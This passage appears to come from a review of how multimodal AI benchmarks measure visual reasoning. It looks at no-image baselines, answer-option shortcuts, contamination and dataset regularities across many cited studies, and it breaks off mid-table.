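Those models are old, and the gap between words and pictures has since narrowed a great deal on at least one kind of problem. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, used puzzles about balanced scales. If three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses, what balances one yellow triangle? They wrote 39 such problems in words and drew 39 as pictures, based on the same kind of equations, and gave them to six models from Google's Gemini family:

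| Gemini model | In words | In pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46.2% | 30.8% |
| 1.5 Pro | 61.5% | 28.2% |
| 2.5 Flash | 87.2% | 69.2% |
| 2.5 Pro | 89.7% | 69.2% |
| 3.0 Flash | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 97.4% |

The paper emphasises that scores on the worded version improved faster, and takes this as a sign of an architectural bias towards language. Its last row of results makes that interpretation doubtful, because Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of the 39 problems right in either form. The older models do show a gap, 33 percentage points for 1.5 Pro, but a good part of it probably came from extraction errors. With only 39 problems per version, the smaller gaps are uncertain. For example, the 20-point gap for 2.5 Pro is a difference of eight problems.

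Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on two other picture tests, scoring 80% on both. One uses matrix-like patterns, and the other uses pictures from which the researchers erased an essential part. Neither test has a text version, so it's unclear from these scores whether the remaining errors come from seeing or from reasoning.

### What current models get wrong

Most of the newest evidence comes from sorting wrong answers by type, without testing models on descriptions of the images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Of the wrong answers in the study, 73% were in visual perception, where more time to reason helped the models far less than it did on text and symbols.

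If the models had the facts and were just careless with them, longer reasoning should have helped about as much as it did on text. But the 73% depends on which questions the exam contains, and the researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. The figure is also based on the type of question rather than a diagnosis of each error. The neon sign question, for example, requires a model to see the colours, but also to count letters and keep the words in order.

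*TuringSpace* (2026) assigns a cause to each failure. Its tasks are interactive versions of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Misreading the screen caused 57.1% of the failures, most often because the model misjudged depth. Reasoning errors caused 35.5%, and clumsy use of the controls caused the rest. Misreading also caused 35 of the 63 failures on tasks that involve mentally turning, folding or cutting an object, which are supposed to test reasoning. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Misreading accounted for 39 of those 56 extra failures, so GPT-6 Astra did better largely because it read the screen better.

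Such figures depend on how the researchers separate seeing from reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) divides 8,573 failures into perception (53%), abstract reasoning (5%) and "latent inference" (41%), which means working out facts that the picture implies but doesn't show. If latent inference counts as reasoning, the split is nearly even, but if it counts as seeing, only 5% of the failures are due to reasoning.

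A model's working can show whether it failed at seeing or at reasoning in a particular case. In an example from *Do You See Me* (2025), a model had to count the black dots in certain parts of a drawing. It listed 2, 2, 1, 0 and 2 dots and added them correctly to get 7, but the right answer was 4, so the error was in the counts.

*Geometric Parrots* (2026) concludes instead that failures are concentrated in combining steps. The models it tested did best on questions that mainly require looking. Their lead over a baseline of always giving the same answer shrank as the questions called for comparison, measurement and several steps. On the fourth of five levels, some scores fell below that baseline.

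However, misreading the picture could produce some of the same pattern, because a question with several steps usually requires more facts from the picture. If a model reads each fact correctly 90% of the time, it will get all four facts in a four-fact question right only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even if its reasoning is perfect. Giving the model those facts in words would help show which explanation is right.

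### When a description misleads the diagnosis

The argument from descriptions assumes that a faithful description changes only how the model gets the facts. If the description omits something that matters, even a model that reasons well will fail, and a failure to extract facts from the image will look like a reasoning failure. If the description gives away part of the solution, a reasoning failure will look like a perception failure. The rules for the reference descriptions in *VRIQ* guard against both errors.

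Models may also reason better over text than over image tokens, even when they have extracted everything they need from the image. Writing the description more carefully doesn't rule this out. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* cites work by Sun and colleagues, who gave models the same text either as plain text or as a picture. With the picture, the models wrote much shorter answers and skipped calculations. If a model can read the words in a picture but still skips the working, a better score with plain text doesn't prove that it failed to see the image correctly.

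One way to check is to have the model describe the image and then solve the puzzle using both the image and its description. If the description is right and the answer improves, the model extracted the facts well enough but needed to put them into words before reasoning about them. If the description is wrong, the model failed to extract the facts from the image. The describe-then-solve test in *VRIQ* comes close to this, although writing a description also lets the model do more reasoning before it answers.

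These checks are of little use for puzzles that are hard to put into words. Fu and colleagues found that captions recover most of the accuracy when a picture is largely text, as in an infographic, but much less for spatial tasks and relations between objects. "The cube is behind the sphere" is easy to write, but a scene with ten objects has 45 pairs, and a caption writer will mention only a few of them. Captions also tend to omit small differences in angle, spacing or alignment, and they can't easily describe how a solid shape would look from the other side. The describe-then-solve test in *VRIQ* leaves out the rotation and three-dimensional puzzles because text couldn't convey their important details.

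Pictures with a part missing are also difficult because the caption can either give away the answer or make the puzzle impossible, depending on whether it mentions, for example, a bicycle without a pedal or just a bicycle.

Coordinates can hold nearly all of this detail, but the model then has to rebuild the picture from numbers. If it gets the puzzle wrong, it could have rebuilt the picture incorrectly, which is closer to a failure of seeing than of reasoning, even though the input was text.

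## How often models succeed with the image removed

Without the image or a description of it, models' scores fall to chance level on some tests, but on others they keep half or more of their original score.

### A hundred picture puzzles

Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, took their puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists set each other riddles, ciphers and logic problems. Whoever posts a puzzle there normally knows the answer already and marks the reply that gets it right, which provides an answer key. For the image test, the researchers chose 100 puzzles that have a picture in the question and an answer that can be written as text. They gave these to the two models that had done best on the site's text-only puzzles, once with the pictures and once without:

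| Model | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.5% (54 of 99) | 31.6% (31 of 98) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.5% (60 of 93) | 28.1% (27 of 96) |

The totals fall short of 100 because some runs failed. GPT-6.1 Sol ran out of time on seven puzzles when it had the image. Models tend to run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest, so its 64.5% slightly overstates its accuracy. Counting those seven as wrong lowers its score to 60%.

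Without the pictures, Opus 5.5 kept more than half of its score and GPT-6.1 Sol kept a little under half. Their visual dependence is about 0.42 and 0.56, respectively.

Luck is unlikely to explain why the models solved around thirty puzzles in a hundred without the image. They had to write their own answers, and a puzzle with several parts counted only if every part was right. Even if a blind guess worked one time in twenty, which seems generous, guessing would solve only about five in a hundred. Lenient marking is a bigger concern, because another model judged every answer that didn't match the reference exactly. But three different judges agreed on 95 to 97% of verdicts on the text-only puzzles, so leniency would probably account for only a few of the thirty.

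The remaining text often contained more than a question, though. A post on the site can include a story, rules and several clues, and these posts were not written to test vision. Nineteen of the 100 puzzles also included hints from their writers, which were left in. The short label that the site attaches to each image was apparently left in too. This label is often a stock phrase, but where a writer had typed a real description, the model still had some description of the image, as in the description condition.

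The value of the picture varied with the type of puzzle. Sharma and colleagues used the website's own tags, and a puzzle can have more than one:

| Tag | Puzzles | Image gain, Opus 5.5 | Image gain, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 9 | 66.7 points | 66.7 points |
| Knowledge | 16 | 56.2 points | 47.5 points |
| Visual | 27 | 44.4 points | 52.5 points |
| Mathematics | 17 | 17.6 points | at least 34 points |
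| Geometry | 11 | 0 points | at least 34 points |

Pattern puzzles are the closest to the matrices in the earlier sections, and both models needed the picture for most of them. Opus 5.5 solved 63.6% of the geometry puzzles with or without the figure, perhaps because the text often states the lengths and angles. These samples are small, though: 63.6% is only seven puzzles out of 11, and the 17.6-point gain in mathematics is three out of 17. GPT-6.1 Sol gained a good deal from the pictures on both types, so the text may be enough for one model to solve a puzzle but not for another.

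The models might also have remembered the answers, since the website is public. Sharma and colleagues checked this with 20 puzzles posted in May and June 2026, after the end of GPT-6.1 Sol's training data. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 31.6% of these without the images, compared with 25.5% of the puzzles from 2020 or earlier. Opus 5.5 shows the same pattern (36.8% and 31.2%), but its training data may include some of the newer puzzles. Sharma and colleagues conclude that recall is not the explanation. It can't be the main explanation for GPT-6.1 Sol, because a model relying mainly on recall would have solved almost none of the new puzzles. However, 31.6% is about six puzzles out of 19, so the check could easily miss a smaller contribution from memory.

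### Tennis, two and yes

Researchers knew about this problem by the mid-2010s, when the standard test was VQA (short for "visual question answering"), a set of about 614,000 questions that people had written about photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was correct for 39% of those beginning "How many". "Yes" was correct for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". People wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless they could see one.

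A model trained on the questions alone scored 48.2%. This was about 80% of the score of the best model with access to the photographs, the winner of the 2016 VQA competition, which scored 60.4%.

Those systems had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions and answers from the same collection, so they could learn how often "tennis" was the right answer. Current models often lack this advantage.

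Goyal and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by pairing the photographs. For each question, they asked people to find a similar photograph with a different answer. A model that receives only the question will answer the same way for both photographs, so it can be right about at most one of them. The question-only model's score fell to 43.0%, while the best model scored 59.1%. The score didn't fall further partly because people couldn't find a suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions.

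A year later, *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) rearranged the same questions so that common answers in the training set were uncommon in the test. For instance, the usual sport was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. On the original version of VQA, this reduced the question-only model's score from 48.2% to 20.2%. The score of the best model that saw the photographs also fell, from 61.0% to 34.4%.

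That second drop is evidence that the best image model relied heavily on answer frequencies even when it was given the photograph. A no-image test can't show this. The model was particularly weak at counting. Before the rearrangement, it scored 34.6% on questions with a number as the answer, and the question-only model scored 33.7%, so the photographs added less than one percentage point.

### What survives on current benchmarks

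In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 18 widely used benchmarks containing 23,250 questions. Five models answered each question eight times without its picture. On AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about school science diagrams, the models averaged 66.7%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. On MMMU, the illustrated university questions from the earlier sections, they averaged 51.2%, compared with about 26% for chance. The models were small and cheap, such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so larger ones might do better.

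More than half of the 40 answers were right for 9,465 of the questions, or 40.7% (for yes/no questions, Yuan and colleagues required more than 80%). This criterion is stricter than a high average, because a model guessing among four options would rarely be right so consistently. But all the models can favor the same option and be right by coincidence, which repeating the question doesn't rule out.

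Asadi and colleagues tested stronger models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used three medical and three general benchmarks, and two of the six consist of questions about videos. They gave the models the same prompt with and without the image or video, so the prompt still referred to it when it was missing. Without the images and videos, each model kept 70 to 80% of its accuracy, averaged over the six benchmarks. The share ranged from 60 to 99% between benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

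It is easier for a model to keep a large share of its accuracy without the images on some tests than on others. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of yes/no questions about scans. Random guessing would score 50%, which is 71% of the accuracy of a model that scores 70% with the images.

For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also give the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images. In percentages, with the image condition first, the results are:

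| Benchmark | Chance level | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 20% | 61.5 → 43.8 | 63.5 → 44.9 | 68.8 → 32.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) | 20% | 65.5 → 43.9 | 65.9 → 49.2 | 77.8 → 37.9 |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 25% | 76.0 → 47.9 | 68.0 → 49.6 | 81.0 → 44.6 |

All nine no-image scores are well above chance. Asadi and colleagues also write that every model, on every benchmark, scored more points without the images than it gained from adding them, but Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on both medical benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for instance, it scored 32 points without the images and gained 37 from adding them.

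On these three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy. To average 70% over all six, it would need to have kept about 90% on the other three. That is possible, especially since those three include yes/no questions, but the counts may also come from a different run. In either case, "70 to 80%" is a poor guide to how the best of these models did on the harder medical questions.

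Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMMU-Pro after attaching an image encoder to a later model, GLM-5.3. It scored 62.9% with images and 41.9% without. Their version of the test has more options per question, which lowers the chance level to 12.2%, so the no-image score is further above chance than the similar scores in the table. The score is also surprising because MMMU-Pro's designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

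Other recent tests show larger losses. In *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean counterpart of MMMU, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.2% to 20.4% without the images, and GPT-5-Mini fell from 21.3% to 9.8%. Both lost slightly more than half of their accuracy. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions. Overall, 36% of their answers were right with the images and 21% without. For ten of the models, the runs with and without images also differed in small ways, such as how the options were formatted.

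The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models, which know more, need images less. Among the eight open models in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, average visual dependence was 73 to 74% for the smallest and 68 to 70% for the largest. But in the table above, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest scores with images and the lowest without them. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, the gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points with images and 18.5 without, so much of the best models' lead depended on the images.

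The format of the question also makes a large difference. For *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), researchers gave 4,751 questions to five models without the images and counted how often at least one was right. The overall figure was 46.1%, which sounds like a serious leak. For multiple-choice questions it was 61.0%, but five models guessing at random would have reached 69.9%. Only the 1,935 open-ended questions give a figure that is hard to put down to luck, and there it was 17.5%. (A limit on the length of replies cut some answers short, so the true figure may be higher.)

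### Tests that collapse

*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* includes benchmarks at both extremes. These are average scores for its eight models, with a sample question from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Sample question | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Write a caption for the region marked in red | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| CountBench | How many headsets are there? | 78.6% | 9.5% |
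| InfoVQA | Which social platform has a heavily female audience? | 66.0% | 16.9% |
| CLEVR | How many objects are either cubes or cylinders? | 88.8% | 38.2% |
| MMMU | What are the overhead costs per unit if 30,000 units are produced? | 46.5% | 42.7% |

The RefCOCO question could accompany any picture and comes with no answer options, so a model without the image has no information about what is in the marked region. The CountBench question names the objects but doesn't give their number. The counts in that benchmark run from two to ten, so a random guess would be right about 11% of the time, close to the models' 9.5%.

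CLEVR questions also ask about a particular scene, but they have few possible answers. Objects come in only three shapes, many questions need only a yes or no, and the counts are small. A score of 38% without the image therefore indicates less leakage than it seems to. In InfoVQA, someone who knows social media could name a likely platform without seeing the infographic.

MMMU's image gain of about four points, averaged over eight models, could mean that the questions don't need their images or that the models can't use them. Both seem to be true. Without the images, two of the largest models scored almost the same, 47.6% for InternVL3.5-30B and 46.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B (calculated from their visual dependence). With the images, Qwen3-VL-30B rose to 58.0%, while InternVL3.5-30B fell to 45.3%. The average therefore makes MMMU look even less dependent on its images than it is for a model that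 reads them well.

Among the newest tests, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* has one of the steepest drops in score when the visuals are removed. Its 522 tasks ask what people would infer at a glance from a photograph or video, such as why somebody has stopped running after a bus. The model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them, and it solved only four tasks on all three blind attempts. The successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers, where the model chose one and made up details to support it. Its blind score was higher on the video tasks (11.7%) than on the photograph tasks (2.4%), so the wording of some video questions may give away part of the answer.

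This can be compared with GPT-6.1 Sol's 28.1% on the Stack Exchange puzzles, because neither test has answer options and both models come from OpenAI. The most likely reason for the difference is how much of the problem is in the text. The relevant facts for the bus question are in the video, whereas a puzzle post may state most of its relevant facts in the text and use its picture as an illustration.

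Weaker models show the same sharp drop on questions that are easy with the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, six open models scored 40 to 69% on the simplest set of questions with the images and 5 to 9% without them.

The subject of a test does not by itself determine how well models do without the images. In the six-benchmark comparison by Asadi and colleagues, removing the images reduced accuracy least on medical questions. They suggest that medicine is more statistical than most fields, so a model that knows which diseases are common can often guess well. But on the closed questions in *MMBU* (2026), a biomedical benchmark designed to test perception, five models without the images averaged 0.182 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random answers would get 0.180. Medical questions can therefore depend on their images as much as any others, and a fixed set of answer options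 doesn't necessarily reveal the right one.

In the tests where scores collapse without the image, the questions would make equally good sense with many different pictures, and the right answer would change with the picture. Goyal and colleagues paired their photographs to create this situation. By contrast, when a geometry problem gives the measurements in the text or a medical case includes a full patient history, the words alone may leave only one plausible answer.

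### Comparing different questions is not a no-image test

All the comparisons so far use the same questions with and without their pictures. A common mistake is to compare questions that have pictures with other questions that never had any.

In *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs*, Igualde-Sáez, Rhomrasi and colleagues (2025) gave nine models problems from the Math Kangaroo, an international multiple-choice competition for schoolchildren. They used exam papers from 2014 to 2024 in four languages and scored problems with and without figures separately. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 45.4% of the problems with figures and 75.9% of those without. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B solved 15.0% and 16.5%, respectively.

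The 16.5% comes from different problems that were complete without a diagram, not from the same problems with their diagrams removed. The abstract nevertheless describes the results of some models as "nearly unchanged without visual input" and presents this as a sign that they make too little use of diagrams.

Suppose a model scores 50% on 100 problems with figures and 50% on 100 other problems without figures. The Kangaroo comparison would give the same result whether the model ignores every figure or needs every one. If it ignores them, it would still score 50% on the first set with the figures removed, and its visual dependence would be 0. If it needs them, its score would fall to the chance level of 20%, and its visual dependence would be 0.6.

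The two groups of problems differ in other ways. Igualde-Sáez and colleagues note that papers for older pupils contain fewer images, and that the models' accuracy rose with the level of the paper. They suggest the two are linked, but differences in topic and wording could also affect the scores. Gemini's 30-point gap is also weak evidence about reliance on pictures, since the problems with figures may be harder.

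Llama's results are particularly weak evidence for the claim. The model did worse than random guessing on both groups, and it often gave no answer when its result didn't match any of the options. It got so few questions right in either group that a missing figure could hardly have lowered its accuracy.

A proper test would give the models the same problems with and without their figures. The models would probably still solve some problems without the figures, because the researchers observed that models do well when the figure only supports information already in the text. Problems whose answer options are pictures would need to be handled separately.

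In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.8% on the text-only puzzles and 64.5% on those with pictures. Sharma and colleagues point out that the two sets contain different kinds of puzzle, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the pictures. When they withheld the pictures from the second set, the model's score fell by 35 percentage points.

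## How a right answer is reached without the image

A model can get a picture question right without the picture in at least five ways:

- The question text already contains the whole problem.
- General knowledge makes one answer likely.
- The answer options give the answer away.
- The item was in the model's training data.
- The dataset has regularities that a model can learn.

A no-image score adds all of these together, although they call for different repairs and only some of them involve reasoning. Yuan and colleagues blame the high no-image scores in their audit mainly on general knowledge and on leaks in the wording of questions and options. Those are the causes that someone can spot by reading a single question. Contamination and dataset regularities are much harder to notice that way. (Whether a model takes any of these routes when it also has the picture is a separate question.)

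### The text contains the problem

A geometry question might read, "In triangle ABC, the angle at B is a right angle, AB is 6 cm and BC is 8 cm. How long is AC?" The drawing beside it shows the triangle with the same lengths marked. The text alone is enough to calculate the answer, √(6² + 8²) = 10 cm.

A model that answers this question without the drawing has done the intended mathematics, and only its ability to read a diagram remains untested. If the writer gave the two lengths only in the drawing, the model would need the drawing to answer.

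Besides the geometry puzzles mentioned earlier, this probably accounts for many of the mathematics puzzles in *PUZZLING-BENCH*. Sharma and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 solved ten of the 17 (58.8%) without their images.

Text can also reveal part of the picture by presupposing it. The question "What is the man on the ladder holding?" reveals that a man is on a ladder and holding something, so "a paintbrush" is a decent guess.

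### General knowledge makes one answer likely

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the benchmark VSI-Bench, "How tall is the refrigerator?", which is meant to test whether a model can judge size from a video of a room. Most refrigerators are of similar height, and VSI-Bench gives more credit the closer an answer is to the true number. A model that answers with the usual height will therefore score well without the video.

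This kind of knowledge gives the right answer as often as the pictures are typical. It would fail on a hotel minibar, and a benchmark with enough minibars would expose models that rely on it. Questions about dishwashers are even easier to answer without the image than questions about refrigerators, because dishwashers hardly vary in size. Brown and colleagues suggest dropping such questions or choosing more varied examples.

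On MMMU, the illustrated university questions, the knowledge that helps is academic. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, which may be an underestimate because Brown and colleagues counted its refusals as wrong answers. They also compared three sizes of one vision-language model. Its no-image score rose with the size of its language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. Larger language models generally know more, so this fits the idea that knowledge explains much of the success on MMMU without images.

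### What the options give away

Researchers study the answer options with options-only tests, in which a model sees the options but not the question. Most of this work uses questions that never had a picture, but it is still relevant to picture tests because a model that isn't shown the image usually still sees the options, along with the question.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) reported the first results with modern language models in *Artifacts or Abduction*. They gave four open models the answer options from three well-known text tests, without the questions, and 5 to 25 solved examples. One test was the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions also abbreviated to ARC but unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer.

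The highest score was LLaMA-2 70B's 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing would give 25%. The task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage. People wrote the correct continuations and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have been enough to tell them apart.

Balepur and colleagues also tested whether the models judged each option separately or compared them. They showed the options one at a time and had the model label each one true or false. If the model accepted two options and one was correct, it scored 1/2, as if it would guess between them. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options, and 1/4 if it rejected all four. On the science questions and on MMLU, a test of mostly college-level knowledge, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together. So some of the clues to the right answer came from how the options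 compared with each other. For example, one even number among three odd ones stands out only if the model sees the whole list.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without writing out its reasoning.

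All 12 models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on the science questions. Reasoning improved options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test. It helped in 25 when the question was included (27 according to the paper's introduction). Letting GPT-5 Mini reason more raised its options-only score just slightly, so models seem to find most of the clues in the options with little reasoning.

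### The odd one out and the implausible option

One of the science questions asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, because the other three belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer. This time the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out, and was wrong.

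The car engine was the right answer and the option least like the others, whereas in the matrix puzzle with the black triangles, the right answer was the option most like the others. When wrong answers are made by altering the right one, the right answer has the most in common with the other options. It can be the odd one out if the wrong answers all come from one category. A model that recognises the kind of test may be able to use the appropriate cue.

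A model can easily rule out other options because they are false or absurd whatever the question was. In one reasoning trace, a model rejected some options because spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice. Suppose the question was which relationship a food web diagram shows. Ruling out two of four options would raise the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%, and if only one relationship is biologically possible, the model doesn't need the diagram.

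This is also why adding options doesn't always make guessing harder. A question with ten options has a chance level of 10%, but if six of them are absurd, a guesser who rules them out is right 25% of the time.

MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU, used a language model to write additional wrong options. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, checked the result with a toolkit that uses language models to find flaws in multiple-choice questions. The share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. For instance, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes, and the answer is "zero", but the new options include "does not change". Average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, but some of that drop comes from questions with more than one correct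 answer.

### The right answer is always third

The position of the right answer can also be a cue. A 2026 study of 3D reasoning gives an extreme example. In one task, a model sees two opposite views of an object made of 10 to 15 cubes and has to say how many cubes there are. The model normally writes its own number. As a control, the researchers also made a multiple-choice version with five options and always put the right number third.

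Without the images, Gemma4-31B scored 100% because the right answer was always the third of five options, and the model chose the third every time. It couldn't have learned this pattern from the test, since nobody told it which answers were right. Apparently it just favoured the middle option. The same habit would have scored 0% if the right number had always come first, and about 20% if the options had been in random order.

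With the images, the study's 12 open models scored 39 percentage points higher on average in this format than when they wrote their own number. Some of that increase would come from having five options to choose from, even if the options were in random order.

In the study's regular multiple-choice tasks, the position of the right answer varies. Always choosing the same position would score at most 37.3% on two of these tasks and 51.0% on the third.

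### Working out the missing question

A model can sometimes guess the question from the answer options. In another item from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Two of these stand out, trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal. The model compared both possibilities, picked "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" as the more likely school question, and answered "trees".

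In 2024, Balepur and colleagues had models write a question to fit a set of answer options and then answer it. They examined 50 of the science items that LLaMA-2 70B got right this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question the model had written, and in 42% of those 43, the model's question had the same meaning as the original. In the failures they examined, the model's question never had the same meaning as the original.

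Newer models are better at working out the question from the answer options, and four short options can be enough. *Test-Time Reasoners* looked at cases in which the model's written reasoning included a guess at the question. When the model answered correctly, the guess matched the original question 83% of the time on the science questions and 77% on MMLU. When it answered wrongly, the figures were 9% and 13%. Some of this difference is expected, since a model that has guessed the question will usually know the answer.

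### Shallow cues and legitimate inference

To find out how the models were choosing, Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 reasoning traces on the science questions by strategy. They found five strategies: recalling facts about the options, rejecting false ones, noticing patterns, inferring the question and using shallow cues. They call a cue shallow if it needs none of the skills that the question was meant to test. For example, one model chose 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest". The other four strategies were more common, and traces with shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer. (On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure.)

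The researchers ran several checks on whether a model's account of how it chose can be trusted. In one, they altered 42 questions that the models had answered correctly, for example by listing the right answer twice. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. In another, GPT-5 correctly identified the model's chosen option from its reasoning trace more than 90% of the time. This shows that the reasoning fits the answer, but a justification written after the choice would fit it too. The researchers treat the traces only as "soft evidence".

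*BenchMarker* illustrates the distinction with four options: a soda can, a Styrofoam plate, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it's the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, since the other three are hard to dispose of, and choose the soda can because it can be recycled. Both routes lead to the right answer, but only the second requires knowledge of recycling.

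*BenchMarker* tests for shortcuts by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Another model judges whether the guess means the same as the original. The toolkit flags a shortcut if the answer is right but the guessed question is wrong. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items they labelled.

Balepur and colleagues applied the toolkit to 12 text benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but the toolkit flagged only 6% as having shortcuts. It flagged 12% on MMLU and 31% on HellaSwag. The researchers conclude that options-only accuracy greatly overstates how many questions are flawed.

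The drop from 83% to 6% probably makes the models look better than they are. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink and then, when asked, come up with the recycling question. The toolkit would count this as legitimate. It would also count a question the model remembered from its training data, and according to the same audit, 47% of TruthfulQA is available online.

The distinction between legitimate inference and shallow cues is a much weaker defence for picture tests, because neither tests vision. A science test is supposed to measure knowledge of science, so a model that infers the recycling question and answers it has shown some of what the test was looking for. If the question were "Which of the objects on the table can you recycle?", with a photograph of the table, the same inference would be just as clever but wouldn't show whether the model can see the table.

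### The item was in the training data

Contamination, where test questions and their answers appear in the training data, can let a model answer even a question that depends entirely on its picture. Suppose an anatomy exam has a diagram of the heart and asks, "In Figure 12, which chamber is labelled X?" A student copies the question and its answer, "the left ventricle", onto a flashcard website but leaves out the diagram. A model trained on that page could answer correctly without seeing the diagram.

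*BenchMarker* searches the web for each question together with its answer. It found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA and 45% of those in MMLU. The annotators often came across exam questions on websites with flashcards and other study aids.

A question that is online may not have been in a model's training data, and the model may not remember it even if it was. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that the search found and 75% on the rest. This gap suggests that the models remembered some questions, but it could also arise if people are more likely to copy the standard, easier ones. The models had no such advantage on TruthfulQA, where they averaged 76% on the questions the search found and 78% on the others.

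*Artifacts or Abduction* tests whether models have memorised the letter of the right answer. The researchers gave models each question with four copies of the right answer, four blank options or no options, and asked for the letter. Only a model that had memorised the letter could reliably do better than chance, and the models almost never did. Memorised letters are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models could still have memorised the text of the answers, because remembering "the left ventricle" wouldn't help a model choose between four identical options.

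Another common check for memorized answers is to compare scores on old and new questions, but it can mislead because the new questions may be harder. On the text-only puzzles in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, all nine models did worse on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. GPT-6.1 Sol, whose training data ends before the newest puzzles appeared, fell from 76.7% to 66.7%, which could reflect memorization of some old puzzles. But the largest drop, from 56.5% to 32.0%, was for Grok 4.7, whose training data extends to June 2026 and could have included the new puzzles too. Sharma and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of memorization and difficulty.

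Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning the name of the dataset significantly raised models' accuracy in tests without images. The name contains no information about the missing picture, so it must have helped the models use something they had already learned about the dataset. That could be particular questions and answers, or just patterns in its answers.

### Regularities that a model can learn

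CV-Bench, a test of basic visual skills, includes questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. An invented example is "Which is closer, the books or the lamp?" Neither general knowledge nor the wording helps answer it. But Brown and colleagues found that when books were one of the two objects, they were the closer one in 60 of 64 questions. A bookcase was never the closer object in the 42 questions that included one. A model that has learned this pattern will choose the books and usually be right.

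VSI-Bench has similar patterns. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". This pattern is visible only across many questions, so no single question looks faulty.

To measure how much a model could learn from such patterns, Brown and colleagues split each benchmark into five parts. They trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. These are its scores before and after training, always without images:

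| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

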